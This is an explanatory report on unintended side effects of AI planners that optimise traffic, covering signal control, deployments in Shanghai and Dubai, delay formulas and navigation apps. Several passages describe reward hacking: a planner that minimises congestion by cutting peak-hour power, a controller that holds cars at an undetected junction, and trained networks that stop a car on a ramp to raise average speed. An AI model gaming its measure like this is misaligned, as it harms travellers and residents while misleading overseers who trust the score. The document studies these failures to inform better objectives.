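# Side effects of autonomous AI planners that optimise traffic and infrastructure

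## What traffic systems control and how much AI now decides

An AI traffic planner is a computer system that uses measurements of a city's roads to work out what to change so that traffic flows better. Most systems in use today set the timing of traffic lights. Some also recommend wider cycle lanes, different bus services or signal plans for a whole district. These systems are optimisers, programs that search possible plans for the one that scores best on some measure. A planner told only to reduce congestion can score very well with a plan that nobody wants, because roads also clear when people stop travelling. The risk depends on how much the measure leaves out, how thoroughly the planner searches, and how much of the city it is allowed to change.

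### How a city manages its traffic

Traffic control begins with counting vehicles, usually with wire loops in the road surface, microwave detectors or video cameras. Cars can also serve as sensors. The University of Michigan's *Improving traffic signal timing with a handful of connected vehicles* describes a system that uses the GPS positions of a fraction of the vehicles on the road. If one of those cars stops about 100 feet short of a junction, at least three or four others are probably in front of it.

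Engineers control the lights at a junction through a few settings. The cycle length is the time the lights take to run through their sequence once. The green split divides that cycle between the streams of traffic, and the offset is the delay between the start of green at one junction and at the next. In an invented example, a junction with a 90-second cycle might give the main road 50 seconds of green and the side street 30, with the remaining 10 used for changeovers. If the next junction is 300 metres on and cars travel at 50 km/h, its green should start about 22 seconds later. A row of junctions set like this gives drivers a "green wave".

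Signals differ in how far these settings respond to the cars that arrive. Fixed-time signals run on historical traffic counts. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) notes that they usually have separate plans for different periods of the day. Actuated signals extend a green while detectors still register arriving cars, up to a maximum. Adaptive signals, according to *Simultaneous Optimization of Vehicle Arrival Time and Signal Timings*, predict arrivals and then optimise a chosen measure such as delay or throughput. None of this required modern AI. Han, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents*, trace automatic adjustment back to rule-based systems of the 1980s such as SCOOT and SCATS, which cities around the world adopted. Controllers that learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning) became more prominent after about 2015, and agents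 built on language models, the technology behind chatbots, came later.

Motorway operators commonly use ramp metering, in which signals on the entrance ramps hold cars back and let them on at intervals. According to FHWA, this helps partly by limiting how much traffic enters and partly by breaking up the bunches of cars that would otherwise arrive together. Many motorways also have electronic speed-limit signs, and operators lower the limit upstream of a queue so that cars reach it more slowly.

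A control centre connects these pieces. Detectors and signal controllers send data to it over a communications network. Staff there watch the cameras and can change signal plans, ramp rates and speed limits across the city.

### Objectives, proxies and side effects

A system's *objective* is the quantity its operators tell it to maximise or minimise. For traffic signals it is very often *delay*, the travel time beyond what the trip would take on an empty road. A commute that takes 12 minutes on an empty road at 4 a.m. and 20 minutes at 8:30 a.m. has 8 minutes of delay at the later time. The learning controllers that Han and colleagues survey mostly minimise delay and queue length.

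People want low delay only so that they can get to work, to the hospital or to their friends in a tolerable time, and no detector measures whether they do. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. Delay is one proxy for good transport, and average speed, which police forces like to report, is another.

A *side effect* is a change the system causes that its objective does not count. For example, *Introduction to Ramp Metering* lists queues on the ramps and drivers diverting to other routes among the consequences of ramp metering. Both are side effects if the objective covers only the motorway. If the engineer adds ramp queues to the objective, the optimiser takes them into account and they are no longer a side effect. Having side effects does not make a measure bad. The Transportation Research Board (TRB), a US research body, says that metering generally reduces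 travel times even after counting the time in the ramp queue.

AI researchers often use "side effects" more narrowly, to mean only unwanted effects. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar) gives the example of a self-driving car that does not slow down for puddles and drenches people on the pavement. Driving fast through the puddle is the correct choice for a car that optimises travel time, because its calculation does not include the effect on pedestrians.

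*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the proxy while doing worse on the true goal. If a city scores its controller on the queues its detectors register, the controller could improve its score by holding cars back at an upstream junction that has no detectors, and drivers would wait as long as before or longer. The puddle case is different because the car does get its passenger there sooner, and the harm falls on something else.

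The last term is *action space*, the set of things a system is able and permitted to do. *A Novel Decentralized Game-Theoretic Adaptive Traffic Signal Controller* gives the usual one for signals: the cycle length, the order of the phases, the split and the offset. These settings need limits. A controller allowed to give a side street no green at all could in effect close the street, which is one reason engineers set minimum as well as maximum green times.

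### Three degrees of authority

AI has the least control when it only recommends changes, which take effect only if someone acts on them. Google's Project Green Light uses driving trends from Google Maps to model junctions and recommend signal changes, and 18 cities on four continents were using it by May 2025, according to *Mobilitate urbană cu AI* by Playtech, a Romanian technology site. Google estimates that the recommendations could cut stops by up to 30%, but Playtech rightly warns that the company's own estimate is no guarantee for any particular city.

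At the next level, the system changes settings itself, within a range that people have fixed. In Beijing's Haidian district, the AI adds between 1 and 15 seconds of green when a junction is congested, according to 北京日报's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026). The system can generate about 200 timing plans in 50 seconds, but the most it can do to a driver on the cross street is make the red light somewhat longer. The Tees Valley in north-east England gives software similar control over 196 sets of signals. The regional authority claims delay reductions of up to 50% at key junctions and about 5,000 hours saved in a year at the six busiest spots, according to tportal's *Ovo uskoro čeka Zagreb*. Those hours come to under 14 a day across all drivers at the six junctions, so the saving is smaller than the annual figure suggests.

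At the highest degree, the system chooses which kind of intervention to make. FHWA, for example, treats metering a motorway ramp and closing it as separate measures. It says that agencies mostly consider closure for safety reasons at ramps with severe geometric limitations, or to manage event traffic and roadworks. A program allowed to close the ramp as well as vary the metering rate decides whether drivers can use the ramp at all, not just how long they wait.

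This third degree matters most for side effects, more because of the objective than because of the size of any single action. Engineers who write an objective for signal timing can leave out a great deal because traffic lights can't affect most of what people care about. Changing how a controller divides green time won't alter household bills or switch off a hospital ward, so an objective that ignores both does no harm. Such omissions can matter once a planner can take more kinds of action. In an invented city, for example, a planner can retime the signals, impose a cordon charge (a fee for driving into a marked zone) or cut the power at peak hours through a connection to the electricity grid. The old objective can still be used to score all three plans, but it has no term for the charge's effect on low-paid drivers or for any effect of a power cut. The unchanged objective was good enough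 for signal timing but is a poor guide to the other two plans.

A city can decide separately what range of actions an AI system can choose from and whether the system has the final say. For example, the system may propose anything from a longer green light to a road closure while staff still decide. The most ambitious deployment of 2026 works roughly this way.

### Shanghai and Dubai in 2026

Shanghai's traffic police use what they call an AI agent to treat congestion. In July 2026 it covered more than 1,200 junctions, 15 key road sections and 5 core areas, according to 新华社's *疏通城市“经络”，“AI”这样缓解超大城市拥堵* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. Zhou Lulu, a deputy head of the force's technology unit, told Xinhua that the earlier model could produce only signal timings, while the agent also offers changes to lanes and regrouped signal plans for whole areas. By December the coverage was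 over 1,800 junctions, 21 road sections and 6 areas, according to 周 (2026), *上海公安通过科技赋能精细分配通行资源 智能体治堵为“车多路少”开良方*. The wording leaves some doubt about whether these figures are for the agent or the older traffic platform underneath it.

The December article describes in detail the case of Wujiaochang, a shopping and university district with about 125,000 motor-vehicle trips a day and some 42,000 parcel and meal deliveries. The agent identified two junctions with regular jams and ranked one as the largest single influence on congestion in the district. The cycle lane there was too narrow, so cyclists and delivery riders spilled into the path of right-turning cars. Cars turning left out of the junction also met a red light at the next junction, so they filled the short stretch of road between the two and blocked the first.

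The agent recommended widening the cyclists' lane and holding right-turning cars whenever the queue of bicycles grew long. For the left turn, it recommended retiming the signals along the whole road. After their own assessment, the traffic police decided to clear the waiting cars at the downstream junction 12 seconds before the upstream one releases more. Evening-peak alerts for conflicts between cars and bicycles fell from over 300 a day to a little over 20. The case is reassuring in one respect, because the agent's measurements included cyclists and they benefited from the result. It also shows that AI can now propose repainting a street, which is a different kind of action from lengthening a green light, although here a person reviewed the proposal before the road was changed.

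The citywide results are harder to interpret. In July, police reported average speed gains of 4.1% at junctions, 14.3% on road sections and 12% across areas. In December the figures were 11.9%, 13.4% and 10.6%. The junction figure had nearly tripled in under five months while the other two fell slightly, and neither article gives the period police used for comparison. One local result has somewhat firmer support. Around Changhai Hospital, where the agent had traced the queues to a full car park, navigation-company data showed average speed up 13.2% while traffic volume rose 14.9%, so the speed gain at least wasn't due to fewer cars.

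Dubai is at an earlier stage. Its Roads and Transport Authority (RTA) is connecting every traffic signal in the emirate to one control centre, in Al Barsha, where AI will use existing cameras to predict bottlenecks and adjust timings. Khaleej Times' *AI-powered traffic lights in Dubai expected to cut congestion* (2026) reported on 5 November that Ahmed Bahrozyan, an RTA executive, had said on the radio that he expected at least 10% less congestion. Four days earlier, the same newspaper's *Dubai's RTA targets 5% cut in traffic, faster services* (2026) had given the target in the RTA's new AI strategy as 3 to 5%. The two figures may be compatible, because Gulf News' *Dubai's traffic lights will soon predict jams before they happen* takes the 10% to mean congestion at traffic signals, which accounts for only part of the time drivers lose. Both figures are forecasts. The available results come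 from the first phase of an earlier signal upgrade, after which the RTA claimed travel times 10 to 20% better overall and a 37% gain at one junction, according to Gulf News' *Easing congestion*.

The RTA also has a planner for its bus network. About 20 AI agents look for gaps in the service, simulate alternatives and recommend changes, according to Gulf News' *Dubai motorists to face less traffic and get faster RTA services*. The planner's targets include punctuality and the share of costs that the buses recover. The cost target could disadvantage passengers on quiet routes, depending on what else the planner counts.

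Apart from the navigation-company data around Changhai Hospital, the figures for both cities come from the authorities that run the systems, and none of the reports cites an independent evaluation of either system. The nearest outside evidence concerns other systems. A forum post by realitista, *Big-data empowered traffic signal control could reduce urban carbon emission*, reproduces the abstract of a *Nature Communications* study of China's 100 most congested cities, which estimates that adaptive signals cut trip times by 11% at peak hours and 8% off-peak. *Optimizing Urban Mobility in Hangzhou*, by Guo and Leong, found better traffic efficiency in the pilot corridors of that city's AI platform. Gains of around a tenth are therefore believable for signal timing, but they are gains on the proxy and provide little evidence about an agent that also redraws lanes.

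### Telling a faulty objective from a software fault

Traffic software can also fail in ordinary ways. 新京报's *AI交警”上岗，提升通行效率也是治堵良策* (2026), a commentary on signal agents at 62 Beijing junctions, warns of broken sensors, extreme weather and network failures, and calls for a plan to hand control back to people. Those risks are real, but this report is about the side effects of optimisation, and a hypothetical case helps to show the difference.

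A company that runs a navigation app releases several changes at once, including a stronger push to route drivers away from predicted congestion. Each change did well in testing. Then seven collisions happen within half an hour on an icy road out of a ski resort. The obvious alternative is a county road that can carry 400 vehicles an hour. The app has a check to keep diversions within that capacity, but it applies the limit to each collision separately. The software divides the diverted drivers almost evenly among the seven crashes, each with its own allowance of 400, for a total of 2,800 vehicles an hour. The county road has no phone reception, so the company receives no data about the jam and the app keeps sending cars there. A 14-mile queue forms, and hundreds of people are stranded overnight in the snow.

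The outcome is terrible, but the objective had little to do with it. The designers had already decided that overloading the road was unacceptable and had written a check against it, which failed because it applied the limit to each collision instead of to the road. If the counting were corrected, the same app with the same aim would stop at 400. There is some merit in the objection that the objective was also at fault, because the company had no measure of the total traffic from all diversions combined, and bad objectives arise from such omissions.

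Missing knowledge can do similar damage even when the code and the objective are sound. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for gulls standing in the street. The cars were right to avoid obstacles, but they lacked the information that gulls fly off when a car edges forward. Engineers later added that information.

A planner with a faulty objective will still select the unwanted plan even if it has flawless code, a sensor on every street and a correct map, because that plan scores best on the objective. Better data may only help it find the plan sooner.

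## Why counting only delay favours removing trips

Suppose a city's traffic department gives an AI planner a single aim, to minimise congestion. The planner cuts the city's electricity at peak hours, so few people travel and the roads clear. This thought experiment circulates as a teaching example without a named author. The learning website 1cademy uses a version as an exercise in a course on language models. The exercise links it to a concern about autonomous systems that dates from 1960, presumably the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warning that people should make sure the purpose they give a machine is the one they really want.

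The story is far-fetched as a prediction about real power grids, but its reasoning is sound and isn't specific to AI. Anyone who minimises total delay using the usual formula for roads will end up with empty roads.

### The delay formula

Transport planners commonly estimate travel times with a formula that *Using Ensemble Analysis to study the effects of Network Topology on Performance* (2020) credits to the US Bureau of Public Roads in 1964:

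t = t₀ × (1 + 0.15 × (v/c)⁴)

Here t is the time a trip takes, t₀ is the time it would take on an empty road, v is the number of vehicles per hour that want to use the road, and c is its capacity, the number it can carry per hour. When demand is half of capacity, the trip takes about 1% longer than on an empty road. It takes 15% longer when demand equals capacity, and 76% longer when demand is one and a half times capacity.

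Subtracting t₀ leaves each vehicle's delay, 0.15 × t₀ × (v/c)⁴. Multiplying by the number of vehicles gives the total:

total delay = 0.15 × t₀ × v⁵/c⁴

Take an invented city and treat its roads as a single route. The trip takes 20 minutes when the road is empty, and capacity is 4,000 vehicles an hour. That is about five lanes at the 800 vehicles per lane that UK guidance recommends for modelling central streets with a 30 mph limit. At the peak, 6,000 vehicles an hour want to travel. Each trip then takes about 35 minutes, of which 15 are delay, and the total comes to about 1,519 vehicle-hours of delay for each hour of peak demand. (One vehicle-hour is one vehicle held up for an hour.)

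Total delay grows with the fifth power of the number of trips, so 1% more trips adds about 5% more delay. At 6,000 vehicles, one more driver is delayed by 15 minutes and adds about 61 minutes to the other drivers' combined delay. Persuading that driver to stay at home therefore saves about 76 minutes of delay, far more than an engineer could save by speeding up the same trip.

### Three plans for one city

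The planner has the same three plans as before, and the numbers here are illustrative. Retiming the signals raises capacity by 2%, the cordon charge removes 7% of trips, and the peak-hour power cut removes half of all trips.

| Plan | Trips per hour | Capacity per hour | Total delay (vehicle-hours) | Change in delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6,000 | 4,000 | 1,519 | none |
| Signal retiming | 6,000 | 4,080 | 1,403 | −8% |
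| Cordon charge | 5,580 | 4,000 | 1,057 | −30% |
| Power cut | 3,000 | 4,000 | 47 | −97% |

The power cut scores far better on total delay because the drivers who still travel lose less than a minute each, and the 3,000 who don't travel add nothing to the total. FHWA describes travel time, speed and delay as measures of the time people must spend to complete their trips, so a trip that nobody makes has no delay. A planner that searched further would remove more than half the trips, because total delay keeps falling until it reaches zero when no trips are left.

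Using the average delay per driver instead of the total changes very little. The average varies with v⁴ instead of v⁵, so halving the trips still cuts it by 94%, and it still falls to zero as the roads empty.

A more practical objection is that a blackout would also put out the traffic lights, and junctions without signals carry fewer cars. But with 3,000 trips an hour, capacity would have to drop from 4,000 to about 1,680 before total delay returned to its original level. The first hour of a real blackout might be chaotic, with everyone driving home at once, but if the cuts came every day and people learned to expect them, the planner would probably get its low score.

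Removing trips can be a legitimate way to reduce delay. Because the curve is so steep, a small cut in traffic can save the remaining drivers a lot of time, which is the main argument for real cordon charges such as New York's. But the delay total doesn't show when to stop removing trips.

### Giving each trip a value

The obvious fix is to give the planner credit for trips. Suppose each trip is worth 30 minutes more to the traveller than the time it would take on an empty road. A trip with 10 minutes of delay then adds 20 minutes to the score, and a trip with 40 minutes of delay subtracts 10. This is equivalent to counting each trip that doesn't happen as 30 minutes of delay.

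With t₀ at 20 minutes, the score in minutes is:

score = 30v − 3v⁵/c⁴

The score peaks where one more trip adds as much delay as the trip is worth. Setting the derivative to zero gives 30 = 15 × (v/c)⁴, so (v/c)⁴ = 2 and v is about 4,757 vehicles an hour. The best plan now keeps nearly four-fifths of the trips.

At the optimum, each driver loses 6 minutes and the trip takes 26, which is 1.30 times its free-flow time. That is fairly ordinary for rush hour. *2025 Urban Mobility Report* (Schrank, Albert and colleagues, 2025), from the Texas A&M Transportation Institute, puts the average peak-period trip in US urban areas in 2024 at 1.26 times its free-flow time. Some congestion is worth accepting if the alternative is that people don't make their trips.

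The repair also changes the ranking of the three plans. The cordon charge comes first with 1,733 hours, followed by retiming with 1,597. The power cut comes last with 1,453, below the 1,481 for doing nothing.

However, the power cut loses to doing nothing by only 28 hours, or about 2%. If the engineer had valued a trip at 29 minutes, the power cut would have beaten doing nothing. At 23 minutes, it would have beaten all the other plans again. So the safety of this objective depends on the value somebody picks for a trip, and it isn't obvious how to pick it. One common approach is to put a price on time. *2020 Global Traffic Scorecard* (Pishue, 2021), a report from the traffic-data company INRIX, uses $14.80 an hour for the United States, following government guidance. At that rate, 30 minutes is worth $7.40, which seems reasonable for a trip to the shops but far too low for a trip to a dialysis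 clinic.

Giving every trip the same value also hides who loses their trips. Getting from 6,000 vehicles to 4,757 means removing 1,243 trips an hour, and the score is the same whichever trips are removed. They might belong to office workers who can easily work from home or to cleaners who will lose a day's pay. A charge removes the trips of people who won't pay it and people who can't, and the traffic count doesn't distinguish between them. Pishue points out that congestion often does the most harm to people with inflexible schedules, entry-level staff, students and low-income families. They would benefit from clearer roads if they kept their trips, but be much worse off if they lost them. The score also counts a switch to the bus as a lost trip, even though the person still gets to work.

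The score also doesn't depend on how the trips are removed. If the planner cuts power only in certain districts, chosen so that exactly 1,243 trips an hour disappear, the plan scores about 1,903 hours. This is the highest possible score, well above that of the 7% cordon charge. The repaired objective therefore rules out the citywide blackout but makes a smaller one the best plan available. It still has no terms for spoiled food, stopped lifts or patients on ventilators at home, and an engineer could add them only after thinking of these harms.

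### How far to trust the formula

The formula is weakest when there is more traffic than the roads can carry, as in the invented city. A road can't carry 6,000 vehicles an hour if its capacity is 4,000. Fu, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the residual queue and queue-dependent capacity*, explain that the "flow" in formulas like this one is closer to demand, and that detectors never record a flow above capacity. In their example, a small network has a bottleneck that can pass 600 vehicles an hour. The conventional method sends 676 through it. Their model, which accounts for queues reducing the road's output, passes 573 and leaves 54 waiting at the end of the hour.

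The formula's origins are another reason to doubt its accuracy on city streets. According to *Innovations in Travel Demand Modeling, Volume 2* (2008), planners originally fitted it to motorway data from the 1965 edition of the US Highway Capacity Manual, and later research found that traffic volume has less effect on speed until the road reaches capacity. *Derivation of a Fundamental Diagram for Urban Traffic Flow* (2008) adds that travel time on a crowded street depends on the length of the queue as well as on the ratio of traffic to capacity. Two streets with the same ratio can therefore have very different delays.

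Some evidence suggests that the curve works for whole cities. In *Impacts of Covid-19 mode shift on road traffic*, Hu, Barbour and colleagues (2020) fitted the formula to US census commuting data from 2010 to 2018 for 76 metropolitan areas, leaving the 0.15 and the fourth power unchanged. The fits look good, but this is partly because the researchers started with 131 areas and dropped the 55 where traffic and travel time had no strong relationship.

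Over longer periods, delay seems to rise less steeply with driving. Schrank and colleagues report that Americans drove 13% more miles in 2024 than in 2014 and that delay rose by 22%. A fifth-power law with fixed capacity would have given a rise of about 84%. Roads may have improved over the decade, and Schrank and colleagues think travel has spread to less busy hours and days. Delay still grew faster than driving. If delay fell along the same curve as driving decreased, halving the trips would remove about two-thirds of the delay instead of 97%, and the power cut would still score best by a wide margin.

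A simple queue gives another check. Suppose 6,000 cars arrive over one hour at a bottleneck that lets through 4,000 an hour, and no more cars come after that. At the end of the hour 2,000 cars are waiting, and the last of them gets through 30 minutes later. The total wait is 1,500 vehicle-hours, close to the formula's 1,519. In this queue, retiming cuts delay by about 6%, the charge cuts it by about 27% and the power cut eliminates it, so the plans rank in the same order.

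The queue model changes two details. The repaired optimum moves from 4,757 trips to 4,000, so the first number shouldn't serve as a target for a real city. Under the original objective, delay is already zero at 4,000 trips, so the planner neither gains nor loses by removing the rest. Whichever model is used, having no trips means having no delay, and no plan can score better than that.

### The 2020 lockdowns

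Much like the power cut, the Covid-19 lockdowns of 2020 removed trips on a scale that no transport department would attempt. Trips to the centre of New York fell by 85% between February and April, according to Pishue, and trips to the centre of Detroit fell by 91%.

INRIX (2021) estimated that the average American driver lost 26 hours to congestion in 2020, down from 99 hours in 2019. Pishue gives a fall from 115 hours to 37 in the UK and from 46 to 26 in Germany. There is little doubt that delay fell, but the US levels are uncertain, since Schrank and colleagues, who also use INRIX's speed data, put the 2019 figure at only 54 hours per car commuter.

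INRIX also published the fall in miles driven for each city, which allows a rough test of the fourth power. Its hours-lost figure appears to describe somebody who makes the peak-hour trip all year (an average delay of 10 minutes on one Chicago expressway becomes 41 hours), so it should be compared with the delay per trip that the formula predicts. In Seattle, miles driven fell by 24%. The formula predicts that this would cut delay by 67%, which matches the actual fall. Boston's 26% drop in miles should have cut delay by 70%, and delay actually fell by 68%. Of the ten US cities that INRIX ranked as most congested, five were within about five percentage points of the formula's prediction. Houston's delay fell by 56%, more than the 45% the formula predicts.

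In the other four, New York, Philadelphia, Chicago and San Francisco, delay fell by much less than the formula predicts. New York's miles fell by 28%, which should have reduced delay by 73%, but delay fell by only 28%. Part of the gap may be because daily miles for a whole urban area are a rough measure of how many cars were on the busiest roads at the busiest times. The test supports the claim that delay usually falls faster than traffic, but supports the exact power less consistently.

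INRIX valued the time that American drivers saved in 2020 at $51 billion. This figure includes the value of the hours that people no longer spent in traffic, but not the value of the trips they didn't make. Pishue opened the report with the havoc that the pandemic had caused. Essential workers and delivery drivers did benefit, because they could travel largely free of the usual jams. But a planner whose only information was hours lost could not have distinguished 2020 from a great success in traffic management.

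Recessions produce a milder version of the same effect. In *Traffic congestion hits a record high* (Rose, 2025), Michael Manville, a professor of urban planning at the University of California, Los Angeles, says that congestion tends to be worse when the economy does well and a little better in a recession. If a city rewards its planner for low delay, the planner will therefore tend to score a little better when people lose their jobs.

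US road deaths rose in 2020 while delay fell. According to NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, 38,824 people died in crashes, 6.8% more than the year before, even though Americans drove 11% fewer miles. Deaths per 100 million miles rose by 21% to 1.34. Police-recorded crashes fell by 22% and injuries fell by 17%, so a larger share of crashes were fatal. Deaths in crashes that involved speeding rose by 17%.

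NHTSA's *2020 fatality data show increased traffic fatalities during pandemic* attributes the rise mainly to impaired driving, speeding and failure to wear seat belts. Emptier roads make speeding easier, so the drop in traffic probably contributed to some of the extra deaths. But it does not explain the impaired driving or the unworn seat belts well, and the pandemic also changed who was driving and when.

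## What traffic measures leave out and how stronger optimisers exploit it

The power cut scores best in the invented city because total delay includes no credit for completed trips. An engineer can add that credit, but a traffic measure can be wrong in other ways. Some of these errors do little harm until a better optimiser is used. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sorted such errors into three kinds: wrong weights, a wrong stand-in for the goal, and too narrow a scope. They trained controllers of increasing size on faulty objectives to find out when the results got worse.

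An objective has wrong weights if it counts the right things but gets their relative importance wrong. Suppose a city wants short commutes and gentle acceleration, because hard acceleration produces more carbon emissions. If the engineer gives acceleration too little weight, the controller may save a few seconds of commuting but emit much more carbon. The value of a trip in the repaired objective is also a weight, and lowering it from 30 minutes to 29 was enough to make the power cut score higher than doing nothing.

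A wrong stand-in is a different quantity that the engineer uses for the same idea. "Congestion" could mean a long average commute or a low average speed. Commutes usually get shorter as speed rises, so an engineer might choose speed because it is easier to measure. The engineer might then discover the difference only when a controller raises speed without shortening commutes.

An objective is too narrow in scope if it counts the right quantity in only some of the places or times that matter. Monitoring every road is expensive, so a city might monitor only its motorways. A controller can then improve its score by pushing congestion onto local streets.

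The categories overlap, since leaving out the side streets is the same as giving them a weight of zero. They are still useful because an engineer can fix a wrong weight by changing a number, while widening a narrow scope may require installing detectors on streets that have none.

### Navigation apps and residential streets

A navigation app's scope is narrow in a slightly different way, because it plans for its own user. When it picks the fastest route for one driver, it counts that driver's delay but not the delay the extra car causes everyone else, which was about four times as large in the invented city. It also leaves out the effects on people who live along the route.

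Fremont, in the San Francisco Bay Area, lies between the jobs of Silicon Valley and the cheaper housing beyond the Sunol Grade. According to the City of Fremont, about 40% of the cars on Mission Boulevard in one part of town are just passing through. The city blames both navigation apps and the shortage of housing near the jobs. ABC7 News' *Bay Area transportation experts say apps may make traffic worse* reported a test in which Google Maps offered commuters a 28-minute drive through Fremont instead of a 32-minute drive on the freeway. The city put up "no turn" signs and extra stop signs, but the apps then sent drivers through another neighbourhood. Engineers later lengthened the red lights on parts of Mission Boulevard during the afternoon commute. In ABC7 News' *Navigating through the politics of Fremont traffic*, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, said that the shortcut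 would have saved ten minutes a decade earlier but now saved less.

Fremont deliberately delays drivers at red lights to deter them from taking a shortcut through the streets behind the lights. An AI signal controller told to minimise delay on Mission Boulevard would shorten the red lights, making the shortcut attractive again.

One city's experience doesn't show how common the problem is. Metz (2022), in *The impact of digital navigation on travel behaviour*, looked at official traffic counts for all of Great Britain. Between 2010 and 2019, traffic rose by 26% on minor roads, from 108 to 136 billion vehicle miles a year, and by 12% on major roads. Metz thinks the most likely main cause is navigation apps, which let any driver use back roads that only locals used to know.

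Both the size of the rise and its cause are uncertain. The government counts traffic on all major roads but only on a sample of minor ones, and every ten years it checks the sample against a much larger survey. The original sample showed a rise of 6%, which was revised to 26% after the larger survey. The revision also changed the estimate for London between 2009 and 2018 from a 1.8% fall in traffic to a 17.9% rise. The government has since begun to review its method because the new figures differ from those of the city's transport authority.

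Metz argues by elimination that the apps are a plausible cause of the increase. Van traffic on urban minor roads grew by 49%, but vans made up only 15% of the traffic there in 2019. If all traffic on those roads grew by 26%, vans account for roughly a quarter of the increase. Schemes to keep through traffic out of neighbourhoods should have reduced traffic on those roads overall. However, Metz had no data on which drivers used an app.

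A more recent simulation suggests the opposite. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues (2026) used routes from services including Google Maps, TomTom and Bing Maps to simulate the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome. They raised the share of drivers who follow an app from zero to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, with ten runs at each step. When everyone followed an app in heavy traffic, drivers used 4% to 14% fewer stretches of road, and traffic shifted towards motorways and main arteries. The share of carbon emissions on these large roads rose from 18% to 36% in Florence, from 10% to 26% in Milan and from 26% to 34% in Rome.

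However, the simulation leaves out much of what residents complain about. Its drivers without an app take the fastest route, with a small random error, so they already have most of the knowledge that Metz thinks the apps gave to outsiders. The researchers also asked the services for routes on future dates to keep accidents and roadworks out of the data, so no app in the simulation diverts drivers around a jam that has just formed. The apps may well favour large roads on an ordinary morning and still send heavy traffic down a particular side street when the motorway is blocked. Metz suspects that they send some local trips onto motorways. After a widening of the M25 around London, traffic rose well above the forecast, and speeds were no higher after the first year.

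Everyone may also lose when too many drivers follow a navigation app. Cornacchia and colleagues found that in heavy traffic the services cut carbon emissions when few drivers used them, but the benefit often shrank as more did. In Rome, four of the services eventually raised emissions above the level with no app, by as much as 9% for Bing Maps. But the pattern depends on the city. In Milan, Google Maps and TomTom still cut emissions by about a fifth when every driver used them.

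*Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) summarises game-theoretic models in which wider use of navigation apps brings traffic closer to a Wardrop equilibrium, where no driver can save time by changing route. Total travel time can then be higher than before, with more cars cutting through on secondary roads, because better information helps each driver minimise their own travel time while nobody is minimising the total.

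Diversion can also help residents. *Who Breathes the Detour?* (2026) simulated the Swiss village of Schattdorf, which has several parallel routes, and found that rerouting lowered nitrogen dioxide around people's homes. Nearly all of the improvement came from rerouting the first 5% of vehicles. This was only one run in one village, but it shows why a planner has to measure the effects on side streets to tell whether a diversion did harm.

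*Traffic jam by GPS* found that most local government measures against traffic from navigation apps worked, while residents' own efforts did much worse. France tried to change the apps themselves. A decree of August 2022 aims to stop them from encouraging heavy through traffic on secondary roads, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns' streets*.

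### California replaces driver delay

For years, California's environmental reviews used the wrong proxy for the harm caused by transport. Under the state's Environmental Quality Act, public agencies must examine whether a building or road project would significantly harm the environment. For the transport part of the review, they traditionally used a level-of-service analysis, which estimates how much the project would delay drivers at nearby junctions and on nearby roads.

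Suppose a developer wants to build 200 homes. The project would fail a city's traffic review next to a crowded junction in the centre, because it would push delay over the limit, but it would pass on the edge of town, where the roads are empty. If each household drives 15 miles a day in the centre and 50 at the edge, the homes would produce 3,000 miles of driving a day at the central site and 10,000 at the edge. The review would favour the project that pollutes more. A developer who still wanted the central site might have to widen the road or add turning lanes, which would make driving there easier.

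The California Governor's Office of Land Use and Climate Innovation's *SB 743 Frequently Asked Questions* makes the same criticism of the old test, that it burdened projects in built-up areas, encouraged sprawl and put cars ahead of people who walk, cycle or take the bus. SB 743, a 2013 state law, led to its replacement with vehicle miles travelled, the amount of extra driving a project would cause. Agencies throughout California have had to use the new measure since 1 July 2020, and delay on its own no longer counts as an environmental impact. Caltrans, the state transport department, applied the same change to its highways. Its *SB 743 at 10* describes the change as a move from judging road speeds to judging how much traffic a project induces.

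Californian cities can still enforce their own delay standards outside the environmental review, and the Association of Bay Area Governments' *Fremont SB743 Factsheet* (2022) mentions site access and traffic operations as suitable uses. That seems right, because delay is a reasonable measure of whether a junction works, even though it is a poor measure of whether a housing estate harms the climate.

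The new measure, vehicle miles, would be a bad objective for an AI planner. If all trips in the invented city are equally long, the power cut reduces vehicle miles by 50%, the cordon charge reduces them by 7% and signal retiming doesn't change them, so the plans rank in the same order as they did on delay, with the power cut first. The measure is much safer in California's reviews because officials use it to examine one proposed project at a time, not to search every possible policy for the one with the fewest miles, and because the law lets them approve a project that would add a lot of driving.

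### The car that stops on the ramp

Pan and colleagues tested what happens when such a search optimises the wrong stand-in for a goal. They used Flow, which adds self-driving cars to SUMO, the traffic simulator that Cornacchia and colleagues also used. In one scenario, cars on an entrance ramp try to merge onto a motorway. Most of the cars follow a standard model of human driving, going as fast as they can and slowing down when they get too close to the car in front. A neural network, trained by trial and error, drives the rest.

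For each car it drives, the network receives only the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly ahead and behind, and it controls only how hard the car accelerates or brakes. The researchers wanted short commutes with little acceleration, but in this version of the task they rewarded the network for high average speed instead of short average commutes.

Small networks learned to merge the car onto the motorway, which slowed the traffic there slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp and leave it there. Average speed rose because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down for it, but average commute time got much longer because the stopped car never completed its journey.

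Average speed and average commute time can both rise at once. In an invented example, a one-kilometre stretch of motorway has 19 cars on it and one on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, all 20 travel at 20 metres per second and take 50 seconds. If it stops, the other 19 travel at 25 metres per second and take 40 seconds. The average speed rises from 20 to 23.75 metres per second, even with the stopped car counted as zero. The average commute is lower at first, but it passes 50 seconds once the car has waited for four minutes. It keeps growing for as long as the car is stuck, while the car's effect on the average speed stays the same.

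Using total delay, the measure from the previous section, would have prevented this result, because it counts every minute spent on the ramp. Commute time is a good enough goal for a controller that can only control the pedals, but it would fail for a planner that can stop the driver from leaving home. Real ramp meters make a milder version of the same trade, holding cars on the ramp to keep the freeway moving, and Minnesota once switched its meters off to test whether the trade was worthwhile.

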